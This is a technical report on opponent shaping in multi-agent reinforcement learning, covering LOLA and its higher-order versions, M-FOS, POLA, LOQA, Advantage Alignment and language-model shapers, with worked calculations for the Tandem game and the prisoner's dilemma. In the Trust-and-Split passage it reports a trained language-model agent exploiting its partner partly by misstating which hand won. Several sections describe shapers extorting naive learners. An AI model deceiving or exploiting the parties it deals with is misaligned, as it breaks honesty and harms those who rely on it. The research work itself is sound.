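# When learning agents shape one another: higher-order learning awareness and the contest between shapers

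## What does it mean for learning agents to shape one another?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent using one of these methods chooses its strategy partly to influence what another agent learns. The word "opponent" is conventional and does not imply a zero-sum contest. Most of the work concerns games in which both sides can gain from cooperating but each has some reason not to. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

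### Naive learning and the LOLA step

Take two agents. The strategy of agent 1 is a list of numbers θ₁, its parameters, which might be the probabilities with which it cooperates in various situations. Agent 2 has parameters θ₂. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the payoff that agent 1 can expect when these two strategies meet, and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for the payoff of agent 2. (Some papers minimise losses instead of maximising payoffs, which only flips the signs.) Each agent improves by gradient steps: it works out which small change in its own parameters would raise its own payoff fastest, moves a little way in that direction, and repeats. An agent that does this and nothing more is a naive learner. Its update is

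θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₁ means the derivative with respect to agent 1's own parameters and δ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The formula treats θ₂ as a constant, but agent 2 is updating it too, so the slope agent 1 measures will have changed by its next measurement. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), a plain-language account of LOLA, notes that such a learner doesn't distinguish another learning agent from a tree. The same terms are now used for language models. In the experiments of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a naive learner updates its weights after every episode, while a shaper observes several of the naive learner's updates before updating its own.

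LOLA evaluates the payoff one step ahead. Agent 1 climbs the slope of

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the step that a naive agent 2 would take next. It depends on θ₁, because what pays for agent 2 depends on what agent 1 is doing, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that LOLA differentiates through this dependence instead of taking the predicted step as given. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and ignoring terms in α² and beyond, leaves a sum of three parts:

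| Part | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | ∇₁V₁ | The direction a naive learner would take |
| Anticipation | α (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂ | How agent 1's own gradient will change once agent 2 has moved |
| Shaping | α (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁ | How agent 1 can redirect agent 2's step to its own benefit |

The shaping part multiplies the effect of a change in agent 2's strategy on agent 1's payoff by the effect of a change in agent 1's strategy on agent 2's learning step. It is zero if agent 2's strategy doesn't affect agent 1's payoff, or if agent 1's strategy doesn't affect how agent 2 learns.

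Papers differ in which parts they keep. Foerster and colleagues dropped anticipation to concentrate on shaping. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, restored anticipation. They also gave the name LookAhead to a rule Zhang and Lesser published in 2010. It includes the learner's own gradient and anticipation but not shaping, so a LookAhead learner adjusts to the other's next step without trying to alter it. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, skipped the approximation and differentiated V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly. This version, called exact LOLA, can behave differently from the approximate one when α is large.

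The look-ahead rate α is the learning rate that the shaper assumes the other agent has. Foerster and colleagues and Hutter both write it as η. It need not equal the other agent's real learning rate. As α approaches zero, LOLA becomes naive learning. In Hutter's reading, an α far above the real rate amounts to looking several of the other agent's steps ahead. Many experiments set the two rates equal for convenience, but Hutter treats α as a choice for the person deploying the agent.

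LOLA in this form also requires agent 1 to know both θ₂ and the payoff function V₂. In some experiments, Foerster and colleagues instead had agent 1 estimate θ₂ from agent 2's observed play.

### Three games

Three games recur in this literature. Two of them offer each player a choice between yielding (cooperating, or swerving) and not yielding.

| Game | Both yield | Only one yields | Neither yields |
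|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, per round | −1 each | −3 for the one who yields, 0 for the other | −2 each |
| Chicken | 30 each | 0 for the one who yields, 40 for the other | −30 each |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates, −2 rather than −3 if the other defects). Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. The iterated prisoner's dilemma repeats this round indefinitely, and Foerster and colleagues discount later rounds by a factor of 0.96 per round. Their agents use memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

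One of these strategies, tit-for-tat, shows how shaping works. It cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates earns −1 per round, while one who always defects earns 0 once and −2 ever after, a discounted average of −1.92. A naive learner therefore has a reason to move towards cooperation when it plays against tit-for-tat, but not when it plays against someone who always defects. Two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but so are two players who always defect. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and the challenge is to get learners to reach a good one.

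Chicken poses a different problem. With Hutter's payoffs, going straight is the best reply to a player who swerves (40 against 30), and swerving is the best reply to a player who goes straight (0 against −30). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other goes straight, and each player prefers the one where the other swerves. A shaper that could teach its counterpart to swerve would get 40, but if both players try this and neither gives way, each gets −30.

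The Tandem game, which Letcher and colleagues devised, has no discrete moves. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and press on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The payoffs are

V₁ = −(x + y)² + 2x and V₂ = −(x + y)² + 2y

The squared term penalises both riders when their forces fail to cancel, and the linear terms reward each for pedalling forwards. Two naive learners stop at points where x + y = 1. Each point on that line is a stable fixed point in the sense used here, because naive learners stop there and return to the line if pushed off it. On the line, agent 1 earns 2x − 1 and agent 2 earns 2y − 1, so their payoffs always sum to zero and only the division varies. A higher total is possible, since the payoffs would sum to ½ at x + y = ½.

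Payoffs vary from paper to paper. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), for instance, sets the crash in chicken at −100 for each player, while every other outcome gives a player −1, 0 or 1. Scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, even when the games share a name.

### One step by hand, and the ladder it leads to

The Tandem game is simple enough to work through on paper. In this example, the agents start at x = y = 0.5, where both payoffs are 0, and the learning rate and look-ahead rate are both 0.1.

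Agent 1's own gradient is −2(x + y) + 2, which is zero at this point, so a naive learner would not change x. The anticipation part is also zero, because a naive agent 2 would not move either. Agent 1 loses 2 for each unit increase in y, and agent 2's gradient falls by 2 for each unit increase in x, so the shaping part is 0.1 × (−2) × (−2) = 0.4. An exact LOLA learner multiplies this by the learning rate and raises x by 0.04.

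Agent 1 raises x to 0.54 because of how it expects agent 2 to respond. A naive agent 2 would then have y set too high for its own payoff and would lower it by 0.008. Agent 1's payoff would then be about 0.015, up from 0. The increase in x slightly lowers agent 1's payoff at first and raises it only when agent 2 reduces y.

If agent 2 is also a LOLA learner, it makes the same calculation and raises y by 0.04. The sum x + y becomes 1.08, and each payoff drops to about −0.086. Each agent raised its variable because it expected the other to yield, and neither did. Letcher and colleagues call such behaviour "arrogant".

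In both cases the arithmetic was right but the premise was wrong. The LOLA step is the correct calculation for an agent facing a naive learner, but when both agents use it, neither faces a naive learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this LOLA's inconsistency. Letcher and colleagues had also noticed a timing error that occurs even when the other agent is naive. LOLA's formula lets agent 2's next step respond to the change that agent 1 is making now, although agent 2 will not see that change until the step after.

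An obvious repair is to assume a cleverer counterpart. Call a naive learner an agent of order 0, and let an agent of order n + 1 assume that the other is of order n. LOLA is then order 1. If h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ stand for the steps that the two agents take at order n, the next order for agent 1 is

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)

with the learning rate set equal to α, and agent 2 has the mirror image of this rule. Foerster and colleagues sketched the idea, and Willi and colleagues wrote out the recursion. Each additional order calls for a further round of differentiation: LOLA needs second derivatives of the payoffs, and order 2 needs third derivatives.

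At the same starting point in the Tandem game, an order-2 learner predicts that the other will raise its parameter by 0.04, and its own best step shrinks to about 0.019. This prediction is correct when the other is a LOLA learner, but again wrong when the other is also an order-2 learner, which moves by only about 0.019. The same mismatch occurs at every finite order, because two agents of order n each assume the other has order n − 1. Only a limit of the sequence of orders could remove the mismatch, and that limit does not always exist.

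### The meta-game and the learning-rule game

LOLA looks one learning step ahead, or a few in later variants. Lu and colleagues described shaping over a longer horizon as a game in its own right, the meta-game. Each move is a choice of policy for an entire episode of the underlying game, such as a full run of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the other agent learns between episodes. The shaper's payoff is summed over many episodes, so it can accept a poor result early on if the other agent learns something from it that benefits the shaper later.

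As Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, a single shaper can use ordinary reinforcement learning if the other agents follow fixed learning rules, because it can treat them as part of an environment with stable dynamics. The shaper doesn't need a formula for how the others learn, but it does need them to remain naive, which is a strong assumption about agents that may be equally capable.

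Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) sort current methods along the same lines in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Some methods, such as LOLA, differentiate through the other agent's update, so they must assume a particular learning rule. Others use a horizon of many updates and must separate naive learners, which update often, from meta-learners, which update slowly. The paper's own agents are sequence models, networks that condition each action on the history of play. They adapt to a partner within an episode, while their weights change only across episodes. Each agent therefore acts as both a naive learner on the short timescale and a shaper on the long one.

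In the learning-rule game, the players are the agents' designers or owners rather than the agents themselves. Each designer chooses a learning rule once, the agents learn against each other, and each designer collects what their agent earns. Hutter studies this game when designers can choose LOLA, among other rules, and set its look-ahead rate. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study a related game in which the learning algorithms are given and the owners decide what to tell their algorithms.

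One of their examples has two firms with a unit cost of ½, selling in a market where the price is 1 minus total output. If both owners tell their agents the true cost, the agents settle on outputs that earn each firm 1/36. If one owner instead tells its agent that the cost is ⅜, that agent overproduces and the rival's agent learns to cut back, which raises the first firm's true profit to 1/32. The owner does the shaping here, through a single choice made before learning starts, and neither agent attempts any.

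This report uses "meta-game" only in Lu and colleagues' sense. Kolumbus and Nisan use the word for their owners' game, and *α-Rank* (2019) uses it for a game whose strategies are whole trained agents. In the meta-game, a shaper sees how the other agent's learning is going and can adjust its behaviour at the next episode, whereas a designer in the learning-rule game moves only once. If the rival sees that choice before making its own, the designer who moved first is called a Stackelberg leader.

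Foerster and colleagues asked in 2017 whether LOLA would set off an arms race of ever higher-order corrections, or whether two LOLA learners would be stable against each other. The question has since broadened to include where two shapers end up when they learn together, and whether they are better off there than naive learners would have been. Does modelling the other agent more deeply end the regress, and would the arrogance disappear if two agents predicted each other correctly? It is also unclear what an equilibrium among such agents should be, or whether answers found for pairs hold when many agents learn at once. Designers may also face a commitment race, in which each party gains by binding itself first, but all lose if they bind themselves to incompatible things.

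## Where do two shapers end up when they learn together?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents that learn together usually end up reciprocating. Foerster and colleagues ran each pairing 50 times. With exact gradients, LOLA pairs finished with an average payoff of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 that two cooperators earn. Naive pairs finished at −1.98, which is almost mutual defection. The reported probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81.0% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive ones.

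The payoffs are easier to interpret than these percentages. The 20.8% can't be the share of naive pairs that reached cooperation, because if that many had settled into mutual tit-for-tat, the naive average payoff would have been at least about −1.79, even with every other pair defecting throughout.

When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled play, the LOLA average fell to −1.17 and the tit-for-tat figure fell to 66.4%. The LOLA average also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.19 with exact gradients.

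Foerster and colleagues also tried matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player shows heads or tails and one player wins if the two match, the other if they differ. Its only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. LOLA pairs played it 98.8% of the time, while naive pairs never did. Two shapers can't gain from cooperating in such a game, but their payoffs were more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.37 for naive pairs. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting an opponent who favors one side would leave it vulnerable to the opponent's next learning step.

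The Coin Game was a harder test, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Two agents that take every coin they can therefore average zero. The strategies were recurrent neural networks. Over ten runs, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. The share fell to about 60% when each LOLA agent had to infer the other's network weights from its play. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't recover the actual weights, and the error feeds into the shaping term.

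In all of these experiments, both agents were shapers. The main result also held up when Lu and colleagues ran their own LOLA pairs, which scored −1.09. It doesn't carry over to every game, as LOLA pairs do poorly in the Tandem game and crash in chicken.

### Training two long-horizon shapers on each other

Lu and colleagues designed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) for the meta-game. In the matrix games, a small neural network takes both agents' current strategies as input and outputs its own agent's strategy for the next episode. A full run of the meta-game lasts 100 episodes. They trained one version of the network with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and another with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best of many candidates. Their main results are for whichever version scored better.

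Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. M-FOS therefore scored better than the mutual-cooperation payoff, while the naive learner scored worse than the mutual-defection payoff. Against the same kind of learner, LOLA averaged −1.30 and the learner −1.52. M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative enough to exploit, then alternated between a harsher conditional strategy and plain defection. The naive learner takes one gradient step at a time, so it never caught up with these changes.

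Two M-FOS agents trained on each other avoid LOLA's regress of derivatives, because neither differentiates through the other's update. But each is an ordinary independent learner in a game with many equilibria, and where such learners end up depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues dealt with this through a training schedule. At any point, an M-FOS agent faces a naive learner with probability λ and another M-FOS agent otherwise. Training starts with λ = 1 and lowers it to 0 slowly enough for the agents to stay close to optimal against the current mixture of partners. The idea comes partly from the tracing procedure of the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which players start from a shared guess about how others will behave and revise their strategies against each other until they settle.

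M-FOS pairs trained this way averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, and their final strategies were close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the agents saw only past play, not each other's parameters. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each in that game, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS played against a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the PPO learner scored −24.62.

Shapers meet other shapers in the last stage of this schedule, but only after each has trained with naive learners. The result shows one route to reciprocity, but not that any two long-horizon shapers would find it.

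In the headline result, M-FOS scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, and Lu and colleagues believed M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA. Only the version trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The PPO version scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is ordinary cooperation. The self-play score of −1.01 comes from the PPO version. The paper gives no self-play score for the genetic-algorithm version, so it does not show whether the agent that exploited LOLA also cooperates with copies of itself.

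### Later methods, and whom their shapers met

LOLA's success depended on how its strategies were represented. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* found that LOLA agents often fall into unconditional defection when neural networks represent their strategies, even in the prisoner's dilemma that LOLA had appeared to solve. Two networks with different weights but identical behaviour behaved very differently from each other after a single LOLA update. Even with the original five-number strategies, LOLA failed to find tit-for-tat after a re-encoding of the numbers that left every strategy available.

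The paper's remedy, POLA, replaces the gradient step with a search for the strategy that maximises the agent's earnings after the other agent's predicted response, minus a penalty for large changes in behaviour. Because the penalty applies to behaviour instead of parameters, networks that behave the same way get equivalent updates. Two POLA agents learning together were significantly more likely to reach reciprocity than two LOLA agents, including when each had to infer the other's strategy.

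Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, stopped modelling the other agent's learning step altogether. LOQA assumes that agent 2 favours actions with a high expected return:

π₂(b | s) ∝ exp Q₂(s, b)

Here π₂(b | s) is the probability that agent 2 takes action b in situation s, and Q₂(s, b) is its expected payoff from doing so. Agent 1's behaviour affects Q₂. If agent 1 defects more often after agent 2 defects, defection becomes less valuable to agent 2, and the model predicts that agent 2 will defect less. Agent 1 can estimate this effect from sampled games, without differentiating through a learning step.

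A LOQA agent trains against itself and saved earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, ten trained agents averaged 0.3 when they played against themselves, where full cooperation would have earned 0.35. Against an agent that always defects, they lost only 0.05, about as little as POLA agents (0.03). These scores come from a league of agents that had finished training, so they don't show what would happen if a LOQA agent and a POLA agent kept learning against each other.

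The same assumption about the other agent underlies Advantage Alignment, which Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted from small networks to language models. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which it does better than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes agent 1's action at time t more likely in proportion to its own advantage A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

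A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

The sum runs over agent 1's earlier advantages, γ discounts the more distant ones, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The extra term reinforces actions that help agent 2 if things have gone well for agent 1 lately, and actions that hurt agent 2 if they have gone badly. This is close to building reciprocity into the learning rule, although the rule is derived from self-interested shaping.

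Piche and colleagues first confirmed that language models need something like this. They trained models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play, and all of them drifted towards greedy play, even those that started out fairly cooperative. They then used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three games, with eight random seeds. In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on their rock-paper-scissors hands, which stay private until the round ends. Over many rounds, both players do best if they are honest about their hands and let the coins go to whoever values them more.

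When each type of agent played against itself in Trust-and-Split, Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 per round, greedy agents earned 27.5, and agents trained to maximise the joint payoff earned 49.9. Greedy agents easily exploited the joint maximisers, which earned only 17.5 against them. Advantage Alignment agents did much better against greedy agents, earning 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0. They also exploited the joint maximisers, earning 44.9 to the joint maximisers' 37.1.

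Piche and colleagues also froze the trained agents and trained a new naive learner against each one. The naive learner learned to cooperate. When the frozen opponent was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run at low reasoning effort, the naive learner learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand had won. This is a good test of robustness, but only one side is learning, and that side is a naive learner.

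The self-play results also have limits. Each agent learned against itself and its stored predecessors, as in LOQA, and was evaluated only against agents trained from the same seed. Training gave each agent access to the other's advantages, information that rival owners would be unlikely to share.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* pairs each shaper with a naive learner in its main experiments, not with another shaper. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with two billion parameters. Episodes lasted 20 rounds, and the shaper updated after every five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each player 1, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper started out cooperative, cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of the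 rest. It did almost as well against learners that initially leaned towards defection. A control experiment showed that the shaper's richer record of past play was not enough to explain the result.

The shaper's influence sometimes helped both players. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Among naive pairs, 90% settled for hares and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper present, both players earned 3.96. The paper shows that a language model can shape and be shaped, at least at this small scale, but leaves open how two such shapers would affect each other.

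| Method | Source | Partner during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Foerster and colleagues | A second LOLA agent | −1.06 each in the prisoner's dilemma (naive pairs: −1.98) |
| M-FOS | Lu and colleagues | Naive learners, then increasingly another M-FOS agent | −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma |
| POLA | *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* | A second POLA agent | Reciprocity more often than LOLA |
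| LOQA | Aghajohari and colleagues | Itself and its earlier versions | 0.3 each in the Coin Game (full cooperation: 0.35) |
| Advantage Alignment | Piche and colleagues | Itself and its earlier versions | 41.6 each in Trust-and-Split (greedy pairs: 27.5) |
| ShapeLLM | *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | A naive learner only | 3.96 for the shaper, 0.10 for the learner |

### How mutual extortion gives way to cooperation

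None of these shapers has a stake in the other's payoff, and several exploit a naive learner whenever they can. Meulemans and colleagues propose an explanation for why two of them would still cooperate. It starts from extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far, and ignore discounting. Suppose one player cooperates with these probabilities:

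| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of −2 is three times the other player's gain. If the other player always defects, both get −2. If it always cooperates, it gets about −1.57 and the extortioner gets about −0.71. The other player does better by cooperating, even though the extortioner gains more, so a naive learner drifts towards cooperation.

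When two of these extortioners play each other, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They therefore get −2 each, the same as two unconditional defectors. But while a player facing an unconditional defector gains nothing by cooperating, a player facing an extortioner could raise its payoff from −2 to −1.57 by always cooperating. Each extortioner's attempt to exploit the other therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more. This explains why agents that keep learning don't settle into mutual extortion. It doesn't prove that they will reach full and equal cooperation, and the evidence for that is experimental.

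Meulemans and colleagues ran the experiment with memory-one strategies and exact gradients, over 32 random seeds. Learning-aware agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started from pure defection. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. This also makes sense of the schedule Lu and colleagues used, since agents learn extortion in the early phase against naive learners, and the later phase turns it into reciprocity.

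In a third experiment, naive and learning-aware agents shared one population, and each agent trained against all the others. The learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another, because the naive learners kept giving them a reason to leave mutual defection and the other learning-aware agents a reason to move beyond extortion. In a population of learning-aware agents alone, no agent escaped mutual defection. A learning-aware agent changes its parameters only after a long series of episodes, so during the series it never sees another such agent learn. It gets no evidence that its conduct affects what others do later, so it has no reason to try anything but defection.

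The results also held for recurrent networks that acted on long histories of play and were trained with the paper's new learning-aware policy gradient. Without being told whom they were facing, these agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. The cooperation disappeared when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from the training population. They also tested the method in CleanUp-lite, a game where two players harvest apples that grow faster if somebody cleans a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Agents trained with the new method shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods.

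Weis and colleagues then tested whether the naive learners were necessary. They trained sequence models, which adapt to a partner as they play, on 100-round games with no separate class of fast-updating naive learners. Half the games were against another learning agent, and half were against a fixed memory-one strategy drawn at random. Cooperation still emerged, across ten seeds and with two training algorithms. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the other was a new method that learns to predict the course of the game and uses the predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds.

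Weis and colleagues also tested the mechanism in stages. An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent's strategy and adopt the best response within the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. With the prediction-based method, each pushed the other towards cooperation within individual games, and later parameter updates reinforced the change.

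So naive learners can be dispensed with, but the job they do can't be. Something has to make the agents responsive enough to be worth extorting, and here it was the variety of the fixed strategies. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told at the start of each game which strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner. They had no need to work out whom they were playing, and so never acquired the adaptive habits that make extortion pay. (For the prediction-based agents, the experiment without fixed strategies also changed the pretraining data, so it removed two sources of variety at once. The A2C agents, for which only the partners changed, collapsed too.)

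### Cases where mutual shaping fails

The most informative test of this explanation uses LOLA itself. A LOLA agent can look further ahead by simulating several naive learning steps of the other agent, starting from the other's current parameters. Meulemans and colleagues found that two such agents cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but earn low payoffs when they look many steps ahead.

With only a few simulated steps, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, which is another shaper. The agent therefore learns both to exploit a learner it can shape and to cooperate with an extortioner. After many steps, the imagined opponent has drifted far from the real one, and only the incentive to exploit is left. If this is right, the low payoffs should come from two agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection. To check, Meulemans and colleagues froze a strategy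 trained with 20 look-ahead steps and paired it with a new naive learner. The strategy extorted the learner into cooperating on unfair terms, which an unconditional defector could not have done. They then added the naive gradient, computed against the real partner, back into the update, and the pair's payoffs improved. The explanation predicted this improvement, which is stronger support than fitting the original result alone.

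A failure of M-FOS also fits the extortion account. When Meulemans and colleagues trained their recurrent networks with the M-FOS learning rule, the whole population ended up defecting. The rule wrongly weights payoffs in the current episode against those in later ones, so the signal about how an agent's behaviour changes a learner's future play gets lost. Agents trained with it defected against naive learners from the outset instead of first coaxing them into cooperating. On the extortion account, agents that never learn to extort have no way to push each other towards cooperation. M-FOS had succeeded earlier with small strategies and exactly calculated payoffs, which were evidently easier conditions.

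Other failures have more to do with optimisation. In the A2C version of the experiment by Weis and colleagues, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some returned to mutual defection, depending on the seed. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment seeds ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied their Qwen settings unchanged to another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. LOLA's sensitivity to how its strategies are encoded also belongs in this group. On the extortion account, there is a pressure towards cooperation, but a particular training run may not follow it.

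Cooperation can also undermine the strategy that sustains it. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that after LOQA agents had cooperated for long enough, they rarely defected and became less likely to retaliate when a defection did occur. An agent that no longer punishes defection is worth exploiting again. Playing with partners that sometimes defect would maintain the habit of retaliating, which may partly explain why mixed populations do well.

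How much variety a shaper needs seems to depend on the method. In the experiments of Piche and colleagues, removing the store of earlier agents lowered payoffs in one negotiation game from 111.4 to a greedy level of 82.7, but made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma or in Trust-and-Split. Keeping the store but removing the shaping term produced greedy play in all three games, so variety alone was not enough. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, a varied pool was enough without a shaping term. One plausible explanation is that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning have to discover from experience that others respond to them, and that they learn this better from random strategies than from their own past selves, which may all be getting greedier. LOLA and Advantage Alignment build the other agent's responsiveness into the update, so they depend less on which agents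 are in the pool.

The extortion account is also easiest to apply when the two agents are equally good at shaping. Contests between different kinds of shapers have had mixed results. The genetic-algorithm version of M-FOS held LOLA below the mutual-defection payoff, so a far-sighted shaper can exploit a short-sighted one. Yet agents trained with the learning-aware policy gradient of Meulemans and colleagues shaped M-FOS agents into cooperating.

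## What happens when each learner models the other more deeply?

In higher-order LOLA, an agent at each order assumes that the other agent learns at the order below. This deepens its model of the other agent, whereas simulating more learning steps only lets it look further ahead. A LOLA agent that simulates twenty steps instead of one still assumes a naive learner at every step. Willi and colleagues proved that if the updates and their derivatives both converge as the order increases, two agents at the limit would correctly predict each other's next step.

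### What each extra order costs

Applying the chain rule to the recursion for higher orders gives

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = α [∇₁V₁ + (∇₁h₂ⁿ) ∇₂V₁]

with the derivatives of V₁ taken at (θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ), the point where agent 1 expects agent 2 to land. The first term is agent 1's own gradient at that point. The second is the shaping term, and it contains the derivative of agent 2's assumed step. That step already contains the derivative of the step below it, which is why each order adds a round of differentiation.

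Computing the higher-order terms is tedious but feasible when the payoff functions are known exactly. Foerster and colleagues computed third derivatives in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where their second-order learner gained nothing against a LOLA learner. They warned that estimates of these derivatives from sampled play are usually too noisy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists high-variance derivatives as one limitation of even first-order LOLA.

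Anticipating actions instead of parameters can reduce the burden, because an action usually has far fewer dimensions than a neural network has weights. In *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent predicts how a learning step will change the other agent's action in a given situation, and differentiates through that change. The paper describes a second-order version, which differentiates through the steps of first-order opponents, and notes that the same construction extends to higher orders. Meulemans and colleagues avoid higher-order derivatives altogether, but their agents learn from watching others update and don't model them at successively higher orders.

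Cheaper derivatives would make the ladder easier to climb. They wouldn't make it converge.

### The Tandem game at every order

In the Tandem game, each order of learning awareness reduces to two numbers. The rest points and convergence thresholds below were calculated for this report from the published recursion, except where the text names a source.

Let s = x + y. Both agents make the same step h at any given order, and h depends only on s. Write it as

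h = (u − 1)s + c

An agent that expects this step from its counterpart expects the sum to become us + c. The number u is the share of a push that survives the other's response. If agent 1 raises x by 1, it expects the sum to rise by only u, because agent 2 gives way by the rest. Agent 1 therefore maximises −(us + c)² + 2x. The slope of this expression is 2 − 2u(us + c), and multiplying by α gives the step at the next order. In terms of the two numbers,

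u becomes 1 − 2αu², and c becomes 2α(1 − uc)

The starting values are u = 1 and c = 0, which describe a counterpart that doesn't move. One application gives the naive learner, two give LOLA, and so on. A pair of learners stops where h = 0, at s = c/(1 − u). The joint payoff there is 2s(1 − s), which peaks at 0.5 when s = 0.5. (Hutter writes the same quantity as −2(s − ½)² + ⅛, but the constant should be ½.)

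| Order | Rest point s, α = 0.1 | Joint payoff | Rest point s, α = 0.3 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 1.3125 | −0.82 | 4.75 | −35.63 |
| 2 | 1.122 | −0.27 | 0.719 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.190 | −0.45 | 3.158 | −13.63 |
| 4 | 1.164 | −0.38 | 0.820 | 0.29 |
| Limit | 1.171 | −0.40 | 1.422 | −1.20 |

The LOLA entries agree with the formula that Hutter derived for exact LOLA. Letcher and colleagues worked with the approximate version, which gives a slightly different rest point:

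s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

At α = 0.1 this is 4/3, where each agent loses 4/9 on average. Letcher and colleagues measured the same average loss in 300 simulations at that rate, so the calculation predicts where the learners end up.

At α = 0.1, successive orders overshoot in alternating directions. A naive learner gives back 20% of any push (u = 0.8), and a LOLA agent exploits this by pushing. A LOLA agent gives back only about 13%, so an order-2 agent, which expects a LOLA counterpart, has less to gain from pushing and stops sooner. An order-3 agent expects an order-2 counterpart, which gives back more than a LOLA agent does, so it pushes a little more. Each change in how far the agent pushes is about a third the size of the previous one.

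The swings die out at a point that is still worse than naive learning. In the limit, the rest point and the joint payoff have simple forms:

s = ½(1 + √(1 + 8α)), with joint payoff −4α

Naive learners get a joint payoff of 0, so the limit is worse than naive learning for every positive α. At α = 0.1, depth recovers about half of what LOLA loses, and more depth never recovers the rest.

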